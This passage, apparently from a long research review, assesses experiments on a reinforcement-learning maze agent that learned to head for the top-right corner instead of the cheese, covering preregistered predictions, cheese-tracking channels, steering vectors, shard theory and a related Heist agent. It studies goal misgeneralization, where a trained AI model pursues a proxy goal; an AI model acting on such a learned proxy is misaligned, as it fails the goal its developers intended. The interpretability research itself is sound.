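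Suppose the mouse normally reaches the cheese in 40% of such mazes and the corner in 50%. An edit meets the 90% threshold if the mouse reaches the cheese in at most 4% of them and still reaches the corner in at least 37.5%. Without the corner condition, an edit that made the mouse wander at random could pass.

The rule also excludes trivial edits, such as replacing a layer's activations with those from the same maze with the cheese in the corner. One respondent objected that these edits were the interesting case, because researchers could look for the smallest set of activations they would need to replace.

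### How the maze network was trained

Other researchers had already trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. It has about 3.5 million weights and 15 layers of learned filters. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and picks a move, with no memory of earlier steps.

The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and the cheese appeared at a random spot in the top-right 5×5 area. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. It was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, until it reached the cheese reliably. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had no loops, so each had exactly one shortest path to the cheese.

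Two details affect what one should predict. In a 3×3 maze, the top-right 5×5 area covers the whole maze, so the network had some practice at finding cheese in other directions. In a large maze, going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward because the cheese could be on any open square nearby, so the network had to learn something about the cheese itself. Nobody could tell from the training record how far from the corner what it learned would still work.

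### What respondents expected

TurnTrout published the questionnaire after the first phase of experiments, shortly before the results came out. The respondents were therefore predicting, but the person choosing the thresholds already knew much about the answers. Only the team's earlier records could show what it had expected.

In another item, respondents gave their credence that, in at least 75% of random mazes, researchers could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen squares by hand-editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations. In a third, they divided 100% credence among three descriptions of the network: it plans over a single objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it has "something else weirder". The table gives five people's answers.

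| Respondent | Cheese-seeking can fall by 90% | Editing at most 1% can redirect the mouse | One planned objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No answer | 22% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 0.5% | "Depends on your definition" | 99% |
| C | Skipped | 25% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 66% | 65% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 50% | 30% | 80% | 15% | 5% |

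Respondent A had discussed the results with the team and tried to answer without using what they had learned. Four of the five respondents thought a single planned objective was unlikely, though they disagreed about what to expect instead. The exception was Respondent E, who had been studying a network trained on a related game.

Part of the wide spread in credences on redirecting the mouse may come from the requirement of success in 75% of mazes, rather than from disagreement about the network. B and D, who gave the two highest credences, answered an earlier wording without this requirement. A, who saw the requirement, thought 75% was much too high.

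### Answers that showed which items were not testable

B's complaint that the answer "depends on your definition" was fair, because nobody had specified a measurement that would distinguish several contextual goals from something weirder. The team later decided that the network's goals were richer than a cheese goal plus a corner goal, which believers in either description could count as a success. But B's other two credences left at most 0.5% for contextual goals, so B had in effect answered the question while denying that it had a clear meaning.

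Some items concerned what the team would conclude, for example that the network contains at least two "sub-policies", one pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. B answered "conclude what you want". E gave this conclusion 85%, and gave 80% to the network planning over a single objective. Together, these imply at least a 65% chance that the team concludes there are two sub-policies in a network that plans over one objective. Either E expected the team to be wrong, or E thought one objective could include both destinations. If one objective can include both, the two items don't test rival claims.

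A pointed out that even "1% of the activations" was ambiguous. If each number in the middle layer counts separately, one activation is about 0.003% of the total and a whole channel is 0.8%. If each channel counts as one item, 1% allows editing all 256 numbers in roughly one channel.

A also seems to have misread some questions. Several items were about how often the mouse's most probable move is the one rated highest by the network's value head, a second output that estimates future reward. Respondents gave credences that the two moves match at least 25% of the time, at least 50%, and so on up to 99.5%. These credences should not increase as the threshold rises, but for decision squares A gave 30%, 45%, 20%, 4% and 1%. They add up to 100%, so A presumably read the thresholds as separate ranges.

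By contrast, one respondent ignored the form and wrote a prediction that is almost ready to score. They were 75% confident that the team would not find a set of fewer than 10% of the activations that it could edit to make the mouse reach cheese in the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time. To count as a success, the mouse had to reach the cheese within the number of steps it usually needs to reach cheese in the top-right.

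### How much a result should change the credences

Another reader asked whether the team had also written predictions like "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it doesn't, I expect that". Without them, the reader said, someone whose prediction fails can easily explain away the error and keep their favorite assumptions. The updating rule that Marks and colleagues apply to personas makes this request precise. It multiplies the earlier credence P(H) in a hypothesis *H* by P(E | H), the probability of the result *E* if *H* is true.

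Respondents gave credences for the hypotheses and, separately, for the results, but not for how likely each result would be if a given hypothesis were true. Respondent D, for example, gave 70% to "something weirder" and 66% to a 90% fall in cheese-seeking, but these numbers don't determine whether such a fall should make D more or less confident in "something weirder".

Suppose the three descriptions start out equally likely, and researchers make an edit meant to remove cheese-seeking. Three results are possible: only cheese-seeking falls, both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking fall, or cheese-seeking survives. Researchers use the questionnaire's thresholds to determine which happened. The probabilities below are invented. "Something weirder" gives no reason to expect one result over another, so each result is equally probable under that description.

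| Result | Probability if there is one planned objective | Probability if there are several contextual goals | Probability if there is something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cheese-seeking falls | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Both fall | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Cheese-seeking survives | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If only cheese-seeking falls, the chance of several contextual goals rises from 33% to

0.70 / (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.33) ≈ 62%.

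The probability of "single objective" drops to 9%, and that of "something weirder" drops slightly to 29%. If both fall, "single objective" rises to 58%, "several goals" drops to 10%, and "something weirder" is at 32%. If cheese-seeking survives, "something weirder" reaches its highest probability, 40%, but only because the other two hypotheses predicted a different result. Because "something weirder" is vague, its probability can't fall or rise much.

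After the experiment, someone who favors a weirder explanation may feel that they expected the actual result, and claim they would have given it a probability of 0.70. If they would have claimed this for any of the three possible results, their probabilities add up to 2.1 instead of 1. Recording predictions prevents this, because they have to divide a total probability of 1 among the results before seeing which one occurs.

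The numbers in the table are also open to argument. A planner might take the position of the cheese from earlier layers, so an edit that hid the cheese would leave it planning its way to the corner. Someone who expects this might raise the 0.10 to 0.50. The same result would then leave the probability of a single objective at 33% and raise that of several goals only to 46%. It is better to have this argument before the experiment, when neither side knows which number will favor its view.

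### Turner's own predictions

Before the maze project, Turner illustrated shard theory with an informal prediction about a similar agent. The agent starts on the left of a maze, and the exit, which might be red, is somewhere in the right half. Turner thought the trained network "may" have one component that favors moving right and another that heads for red things, so that the agent goes right when it sees nothing red and toward red squares when it sees them. The predicted pattern is recognizable, but Turner gave no threshold or credence, and most failures to find the pattern wouldn't contradict a claim about what the network "may" contain.

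A critic complained that it was hard to tell whether claims this informal were right. Turner replied that the hypothesis was informal, but people needed to grade only the prediction and could do so at least roughly. That is true, but if the hypothesis is too loose to determine what it predicts, a correct prediction may reflect Turner's intuition rather than the theory.

Turner did better with the one behavioral experiment he proposed before the project. If the network simply valued a reward less the more steps it took to reach, only the walking distance to the cheese should affect the mouse's choice at a fork. Turner used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance would also matter after accounting for walking distance. A statistical follow-up by Turner and his teammate Peli Grietzer found only weak evidence that straight-line distance matters, but strong evidence that walking distance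 and the cheese's closeness to the corner both do. Respondent D had assigned a 70% probability to the straight-line effect and 90% to the effect of closeness to the corner.

Early in the project, Turner also recorded credences about steering by vector arithmetic, which he had seen work on only a few mazes. He updated the credences twice in March 2023.

| Claim about the method | Early in the project | March 4 | March 9 |
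|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from earlier research | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without further training | 60% | 35% | 65% |

Turner lowered his estimates for Atari agents and language models after vectors for other things failed to work in the maze network, and later raised them after further results. The record is useful because it shows when and why he changed his mind, but it doesn't specify how large a change in a language model's values would count.

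That gap mattered later, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner then claimed credit for having given 60% to the technique being a big deal for language models. The recorded claim was narrower, and Turner had added at the time that whether the method would work well, deeply or reliably was another question. Even if the prediction is read as broadly as Turner later described it, one correct forecast at 60% is modest evidence of foresight. A common penalty for a forecast that comes true is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave. Turner's penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew nothing and answered 50%.

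Turner recorded no prediction for one of the project's best-known experiments. He suspected that moving the positive numbers in one channel would move the mouse, and was so keen to find out that he tried it straight away. It worked, but nobody can now check how confident he was beforehand.

### The missing retrospective

The questionnaire ended with a promise to post the team's answers in a retrospective, which doesn't seem to have appeared. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects four posts from the project: the questionnaire, the main results, an experiment with a vector for the top-right corner, and the behavioral statistics. The main results post left out the team's work on probes and the value head, although the questionnaire included items on both.

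When a reader asked for statistics on sending the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes, Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to every question and had included some to avoid revealing its findings. He guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right about 14%. The respondent who set a threshold of 33% had written "top-left or bottom-right", so one guess is above the threshold and the other is below it. Nobody had measured either rate, and the guesses didn't account for the limit on steps.

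The greater loss is that the team has not published a comparison of its private predictions with the results. Turner credits shard theory with speeding up the project, but said that judging its help carefully would require reviewing his preregistered predictions and reasoning. Without a published comparison, outsiders have only his impression of how much the theory helped.

### Two failed predictions from 2026

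In a small 2026 study, a researcher set a threshold in public and the result then missed it. The researcher trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on seven kinds of sequence. The hypothesis was that a network's activations contain a piece of information if and only if the network needs it to predict the next token. For two of the seven kinds, the researcher put numerical predictions in a public code repository, with a dated record, before training the networks.

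One of these networks learned to continue paths through mazes written out as text. Predicting the next step requires the current square and the goal, but not the starting square. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting square would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained copy. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15, which was larger than predicted.

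Because the threshold was on record, the researcher had to change the hypothesis. The new version added "carry-through", the idea that a transformer copies information from distinctive positions in its input to later positions, whether or not the information is useful. Under this version, the transformer should still not compute useless information that appears nowhere in the input.

The second test used logs of visits to a NASA website and covered both halves of the new version. The size category of the first request in a visit sits at a fixed position, so carry-through implied that a probe would find it, and it did, with a gap of 0.17. The running count of large responses has to be computed and was supposedly useless, so its gap should have stayed below 0.10, but it was 0.29. That count tends to grow during a visit, so the probe might have been detecting position in the sequence instead.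 The researcher added a check for this after seeing the result. That would normally be suspicious, but this check could only have helped the prediction. It reduced the gap to 0.22, still above the 0.10 limit, so the prediction failed.

The researcher counts two successful advance tests of carry-through. One is the maze result that prompted the idea, so it can't count as a test of it. That leaves one success, on the first-request size. The researcher gives carry-through about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

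## Finding and steering goals in a maze-solving network

Anyone can still compare the maze team's results with the claims on Turner's list. Mini and colleagues give the fullest account of the experiments. They looked for patterns in when the mouse goes to the cheese, searched the network for activations that represent the cheese's position, and changed those activations to see whether the mouse would change course.

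### What predicts the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside the area it had occupied during training. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would be correct for 71.4% of these runs.

The team then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With three features of the maze, it was right 82.4% of the time on runs not used for fitting.

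| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The weights are all negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as any of these distances increases. Distance from the corner matters most. In one maze that Turner and Udell describe, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner. In another, it won't make a two-square detour for cheese near the start.

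Mini and colleagues say in their main text that being visually close to the cheese makes the mouse more likely to pursue it, even after accounting for the number of steps. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them are highly correlated (0.89), which makes their effects hard to separate. When Peli Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks whose training had placed the cheese in areas of different sizes. The straight-line distance from the decision square had a negative weight in nine of them, no weight in three and a positive weight in one. The number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative weights in all 13.

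Tests on hand-edited mazes also support the effect of walking distance. When the team lengthened the walk to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse was much less likely to head for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues take the regression's success as evidence that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. But a planner with a single utility function could be just as predictable. Grietzer and Turner sketched one that receives a reward at every step, which is larger nearer the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts later rewards and plans as if the episode continued after it reached the cheese. They suggested that this planner might explain the effects of walking distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner. They doubted that it would fit the data in detail, but thought it was worth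 checking.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Grietzer noticed that channel 55 of a layer about halfway through the network had positive activations around the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive activations moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened cheese-seeking in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. The team then inspected all 128 channels at that layer by eye and picked out 11 that track the cheese. These results are good evidence that the layer represents the cheese's position, though the count of 11 depends on the team's judgment.

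Mini and colleagues tested what these channels contribute to the mouse's decisions by resampling, which means replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

The 40% did not need to be close to 100%, since the mouse's best move is often the same for two cheese positions. But the 11% should have been zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so the channels must also carry something else about the maze. Mini and colleagues therefore claim only that the channels affect behavior mainly through the cheese's position.

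Another measurement supports even that claim less clearly. The team averaged how much resampling changed the mouse's move probabilities at every open square in 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

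Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. However, 70% of their effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place, and this was still larger than the random channels' effect. Turner had expected a stronger result. The team may have picked channels that affect the mouse's moves more in general. The average also includes many squares where the choice of move matters little, so it can hide large changes at a few forks. A reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it. The results at decision squares are better evidence because they partly address this problem.

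### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If later layers take the cheese's position from these channels, putting a false position in them should redirect the mouse. The activation at the cheese's position in channel 55 is normally about 0.6. Mini and colleagues set one activation elsewhere in the channel to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

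To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target. For a path of *n* moves with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

This is a kind of average probability per move, so the score doesn't automatically penalize long paths. Three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 score 0.6.

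On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695. The difference compounds over a path. If every move had the same probability, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move would be 1.3% at a score of 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this gap as evidence that other activations also carry the cheese's position. This is plausible, but the edits were also crude. Real cheese changes a whole patch of activations in each channel, whereas the edits changed one activation per channel to a value the team had tuned by hand. Some of the gap could therefore come from unnatural activations rather than from circuits the edits missed.

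The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. With seven of the channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to under 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. The mouse often ignores real cheese in such places too. The false signal thus seems to act like a piece of cheese, which the mouse may or may not pursue, rather than like a command to go somewhere.

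### The cheese vector

The team's other method was steering with a difference vector. Let *A* be all the activations at this layer. With the mouse at its starting square, the cheese vector is

*v*(cheese) = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(same maze without cheese).

The researchers subtract this vector from the network's activations, or add it to them, at every step the mouse takes. At the starting square, subtraction necessarily gives the activations for the maze without cheese. It may not do so at other squares, because the mouse's position has changed.

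Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving toward the corner rose, and the probabilities of other moves changed little.

As a control, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the layer, which made the mouse's moves incoherent. When they subtracted the cheese vector instead, the mouse could still find its way to the top right.

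Grietzer then suggested that the vector was stopping the network from detecting cheese at one location. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place, even if the walls differ. One vector did transfer to a differently shaped maze with the cheese in the same position, and vectors often transferred when the two positions were within two squares of each other. When the cheese was elsewhere, the vector usually did nothing. These failures are in some ways a better control than the random numbers, because the vector had the same structure and size and only its location was wrong.

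In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The network's design partly explains this. Its filters combine only neighboring pixels, so by the middle layer the cheese and the mouse each affect a limited patch of each channel. As long as their patches don't overlap, the cheese contributes the same numbers wherever the mouse is, and subtracting those numbers exactly matches removing it from the picture. The result can differ only when the mouse is close enough for the patches to overlap. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which subtraction and removal had different effects, a 5×5 maze where the mouse is always fairly close to the cheese.

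One reader proposed comparing the subtraction's effect across layers to find where the network begins to plan. Subtraction at the input would erase the cheese from the image, and it should keep working in later layers while the network is still decoding the image. Planning would begin at the layer where subtraction stops working. The team tried the vector at every available layer, but chose the one that looked interesting and did not report a comparison.

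### The top-right vector

In January 2023, Turner tried and failed to find other vectors that changed the mouse's behavior. After a teammate argued that the method ought to produce more than one such vector, Turner tried again, using Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when it can get closer to the extreme corner. His first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

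Turner took a maze and added a corridor that let the mouse get higher up at the top right. With the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged, the vector is

*v*(top-right) = *A*(maze with the added corridor) − *A*(original maze).

The formula in Mini and colleagues' main text reverses this subtraction and leaves the cheese out of one maze, but their appendix and Turner's description both match the version above.

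Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze, the effect was minor at half strength, strong at full strength, and little different at five times full strength. At 20 times, the mouse became more likely to move down and left. The vector could also work in a different maze from the one it was computed in. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. This surprised the team because nothing in training had prepared the network for either change.

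### Why each vector worked in only one direction

If these vectors controlled how strongly the network pursues each goal, adding and subtracting them should have opposite effects. They didn't.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Little or none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The mouse heads for the corner more often | Little or none |

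The team first hypothesized that the cheese vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have increased cheese-seeking, and the fact that it didn't counts against the hypothesis. The median probability was already 0.81, which left less room for an increase than for a decrease, but the mouse often ignored the cheese in individual mazes, and adding the vector didn't change that.

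Grietzer's hypothesis accounts for the result better. If the vector signals that there is cheese at a certain place, adding it when the maze already has cheese there repeats what the network has already detected. Turner wrote that he didn't know why subtracting the top-right vector failed, but a similar explanation could apply. That vector may signal an open corridor at the top right. The original maze has no such corridor, so adding the vector introduces a new signal, but there is no signal for subtraction to remove.

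One of Turner's odder results fits this explanation. A top-right vector from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse to the center when added in a much larger maze. The program places small mazes in the middle of the image and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is near the image's center. The vector seems to have represented a place in the image rather than a general preference for corners. A reader had suggested that the top-right vector might transfer between mazes because it sets how much weight the network gives to different circuits, but then subtracting it should have weakened the pull of the corner.

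Researchers could test the corridor explanation by subtracting the top-right vector in the maze where the corridor really is open, once the mouse has left the starting square. The mouse should then behave as if the corridor were closed. But the explanation is probably incomplete. In another network, trained with cheese in a 6×6 area, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze Turner reported.

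Poupart, Beynier and Maudet identify a general limit of such vectors in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026). They trained a small network to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. The unedited network took the upper route 43% of the time. They averaged the activations from runs along each route and added the difference between the averages to the network's activations, but it then took the upper route only 41% of the time. The network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever route it is about to take, and the difference there is zero. The vector contains only differences between the places the agent visits afterwards. When they instead used a vector computed from how the activations affect the probability of each move, the network took the upper route 82% of the time.

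The mouse's network also has no memory. The cheese vector compares two different mazes instead of two decisions in the same maze, so the difference isn't zero. But this also means the vector captures a difference in the network's input, and it may not capture anything about the network's goals.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, as a representation of the cheese's position should.

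The objection relies on the familiar practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Someone walks to the fridge because they want milk and believe there is milk inside. If they lacked either the belief or the desire, they would stay where they are. So when an edit stops the mouse from seeking cheese, we can't tell from that alone whether the edit changed something like a belief or something like a desire.

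Grietzer replied that the cheese-tracking channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Some evidence supports this. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. But the team said it did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses any of these channels, so the conditions Grietzer had in mind remain unknown.

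Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Changing where the network locates the cheese changes the target, so it counts as changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself.

Turner is right that motivations must be made of simpler parts, but his definition makes motivations very easy to find. A planner with one utility function also has a cheese-seeking motivation under this definition, so finding channel 55 isn't evidence for shards over a planner.

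The reader accepted that changing an agent's beliefs can redirect it, but doubted that this would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans. Such an agent might have other parts that would allow reliable control, and the reader would call those its values. Turner agreed about the limits of editing beliefs and said he was mainly interested in how training forms motivations.

The experiments mostly support the reader's interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, the vector works only for cheese in roughly the same position, and the mouse tends to ignore false cheese where it would ignore real cheese. To find something more like a desire, researchers would need an edit that makes the mouse walk past the cheese while its activations still encode the cheese's position.

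*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to reconstruct a language model's internal map of a grid world, then judges the model's moves against that map instead of the actual grid. An agent that misses the goal because its map is wrong may still be pursuing the goal. Researchers could apply this method to the mouse by probing the later layers after an edit. The edit changed a belief if the cheese has disappeared from the map, and something else if the cheese is still there but the mouse ignores it.

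The activations may also contain no desire for cheese. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because they hold it even while asleep. The mouse's preference for cheese could similarly lie in the fixed weights that turn a cheese position into a move.

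### Goals beyond the cheese and the corner

The team at first dismissed some runs as exceptions, but those runs later led them to think that the network's goals are richer than a cheese goal plus a corner goal. In one of their main example mazes, the mouse heads right and settles well below the top-right area, and it does something similar in several others. They still think the network has some kind of top-right goal.

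This correction rules out the simplest version of the two-drive account. But it doesn't yet provide a replacement that a measurement could contradict, because "richer" fits almost any further behavior.

A later study of the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the later layers may not be organized by goal. The study compared pairs of mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. In the last layer of filters, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the way was up and 1.9 when it was right. A high total in this channel sends the mouse up, and a high total in channel 73 sends it right.

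In mazes like the training mazes, these directions nearly always lead to the cheese. The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere and looked at decision squares where channel 73 had a high total. The mouse went right at 98% of these squares. The cheese lay in that direction at 33% of them and the corner at 65%. So the same channel pushes the mouse toward the cheese in some mazes and toward the corner in others.

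The study also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time instead of 40%. This confirms that the channel drives the mouse upward. But the result is weak evidence about goals, because almost anything that discourages upward moves should help the mouse find the cheese in these mazes.

The study's hypothesis is that many components each push for a direction, and the final layers add up the pushes. Some of those components might still belong to a cheese circuit or a corner circuit earlier in the network. But someone who looked only at the last layer of filters would describe the network as a set of pushes in different directions and might never think of shards.

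### How shard theory's claims did

Turner says this work provides strong mechanistic and behavioral evidence for shard theory. The behavioral evidence is fairly good, but the mechanistic evidence is weaker. The table covers the claims on Turner's list, plus the two-goal account the team started with.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The network has several goals, each active in certain contexts | Supported by behavior, untested internally |
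| Similarity to past rewarded situations predicts which goal is active | Supported, but a single planner might explain the same pattern |
| Smaller circuits make up each goal, and researchers can manipulate them separately | Partly supported |
| The reward schedule predicts which goals will form | Supported only in outline |
| It is profitable to think of agents as having several contextual goals | Not something a measurement could contradict |
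| The network's goals are the cheese and the corner | Contradicted |

The claim that context activates a cheese goal remains untested inside the network, because the cheese-tracking channels don't switch on and off with context. They mark the cheese even in places where the mouse usually ignores it. If the claim is true, the activation must happen elsewhere, probably later in the network, and the team did not find where.

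Channels 42 and 55 have different effects and the two vectors work in combination, which supports the claim about separate circuits. But if one vector hides the cheese and the other signals an open corridor, any competent maze-solver should respond to them separately. The transfer tests suggest that the cheese vector does work by hiding the cheese. A loss of cheese-seeking alone is also only modest evidence for several contextual goals if a planner that can't detect the cheese would show the same loss.

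The original developers had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese in an area of a different size, which allows a rough test of the claim about reward schedules. The network trained with cheese always in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, while those trained with larger areas do, as almost any theory of learning would predict. Turner avoided looking at the other 14 networks before predicting, with 80% confidence, that the cheese vector would clearly work in at least seven. It worked in nearly all of those that seek cheese at all. This shows that the vector works beyond a single network, but it is little evidence about whether shard theory can predict which goals will form.

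Turner also argues that the results refute a very confident view that reinforcement learning selects goals that maximize reward. Going to the top-right area did not maximize reward in training, yet the network learned to go there. Another reader doubted that anyone holds the view in such a strong form.

Another reader disagreed with Turner on a question that an experiment could settle. The reader predicted that an agent trained with cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right area would nearly always find the cheese, wherever it was. Turner expected contextual goals to persist through many small changes to training. He pointed out that even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area sometimes goes to the corner instead. He guessed, without much confidence, that when the reader's agent missed the cheese, it would end up far to the right and either high or low in the maze.

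## Repeating the test on other game-playing agents

The maze results come from one game, in which the mouse had only one thing to collect. An agent that has to collect several things is a better test of whether each goal has its own circuit. The idea that the agent is a single planner also needs its own test, because the maze researchers didn't look directly for a plan and mostly treated a single planner as the alternative explanation they hadn't ruled out.

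### An agent with four things to collect

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined an agent that plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the mouse's. The agent needs up to three keys (blue, then green, then red) to open the locks between it and a gem. One of the thesis's illustrations comes from an image generator that Google released in November 2025, so the thesis was finished that month or later. The agent's network has five layers of learned filters, compared with 15 in the mouse's, but it mastered the game.

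The researchers placed an object at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded the agent's activations as it walked toward the object. At each step they also swapped in each of the other three objects, keeping everything else the same. If each goal had its own channels, different objects should have activated different channels. Instead, the same channels were active for all four, at different strengths. The average activations for different objects rose and fell almost together during the walk, with correlations of about 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in a later one.

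In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have walked straight to the gem. The researchers then changed the strength directly. When they added 4.8 to every activation in a late layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Difference vectors like the mouse team's were much less effective on this agent.

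The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. These activations jump toward zero each time the agent collects an object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and needs the green one.

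This works for the green key but not for the red one. The red key comes after the green one, so a larger positive constant should lead the agent to it, but in this layer a negative constant was needed. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The researchers suggest "some kind of wraparound effect" and acknowledge that it is hard to predict where a given constant will send the agent.

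A second experiment supports the explanation better. If negative values mark places still to visit, setting them to zero in an arm of the maze should make the agent treat that arm as finished. The researchers did this in three of the four arms, editing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. But this means the edit controls which places the agent visits, not which objects it prefers, much as the cheese vector worked only for cheese in roughly the same position.

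The researchers trained SAEs on two of the layers to test whether each channel mixes several goals that a better method would separate. The agent played about as well with the SAEs' reconstructions as with its own activations, so the SAEs had kept the information it needed to play. But they had not found a separate feature for each object. A single SAE feature could send the agent to different objects depending on how strongly the researchers activated it, as a single channel could.

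Most of the successful edits to single channels and features used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the researchers treat them as evidence about what the weights make possible, not about how the agent normally picks a target. The experiment with the arms is more trustworthy because it used zero, which is within the normal range. The researchers also say they can't be sure that adding a constant engages the mechanism the agent normally uses.

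So the study contradicts one version of "one circuit per goal", in which each goal has its own channels or SAE features in the layers that select a target. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which goals can be different states of the same channels and researchers can still switch the agent from one goal to another. It is also consistent with separate circuits for recognizing objects. In the first layer, five channels could each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, another five the red key, and three the gem. The network seems to recognize the objects separately and then use shared circuitry to pursue them.

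Shard theory's claim about context is better supported here than it was with the mouse, because these activations clearly change as the game goes on. But a single planner's activations would change too, because it would need to track which keys it had. The agent's detour to the blue key when it could already reach the gem is evidence against a planner that values only the gem. A defender of the single-planner view could reply that the agent's one goal is to collect everything in order. That would fit the agent's behavior, but the defender should have stated this goal before the test.

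### A search for the context that activates the cheese goal

The maze team never found the part of the network where context might activate a cheese goal. A later study of the same network looked for it, based on the hypothesis that cheese affects the mouse only when the mouse is close to it.

The mouse's behavior fit this. In a maze with no walls and no cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, its moves had no consistent direction. Adding cheese changed its moves nearby but had little effect farther away. But these mazes were unlike anything in training, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the aimlessness.

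The activations, however, contradicted the study's prediction that the internal trace of the cheese would also be local. Probes on almost any layer could detect whether the maze contained cheese, usually with perfect accuracy, wherever the mouse was. But the cheese was easy to detect, since a maze without it contains only the mouse.

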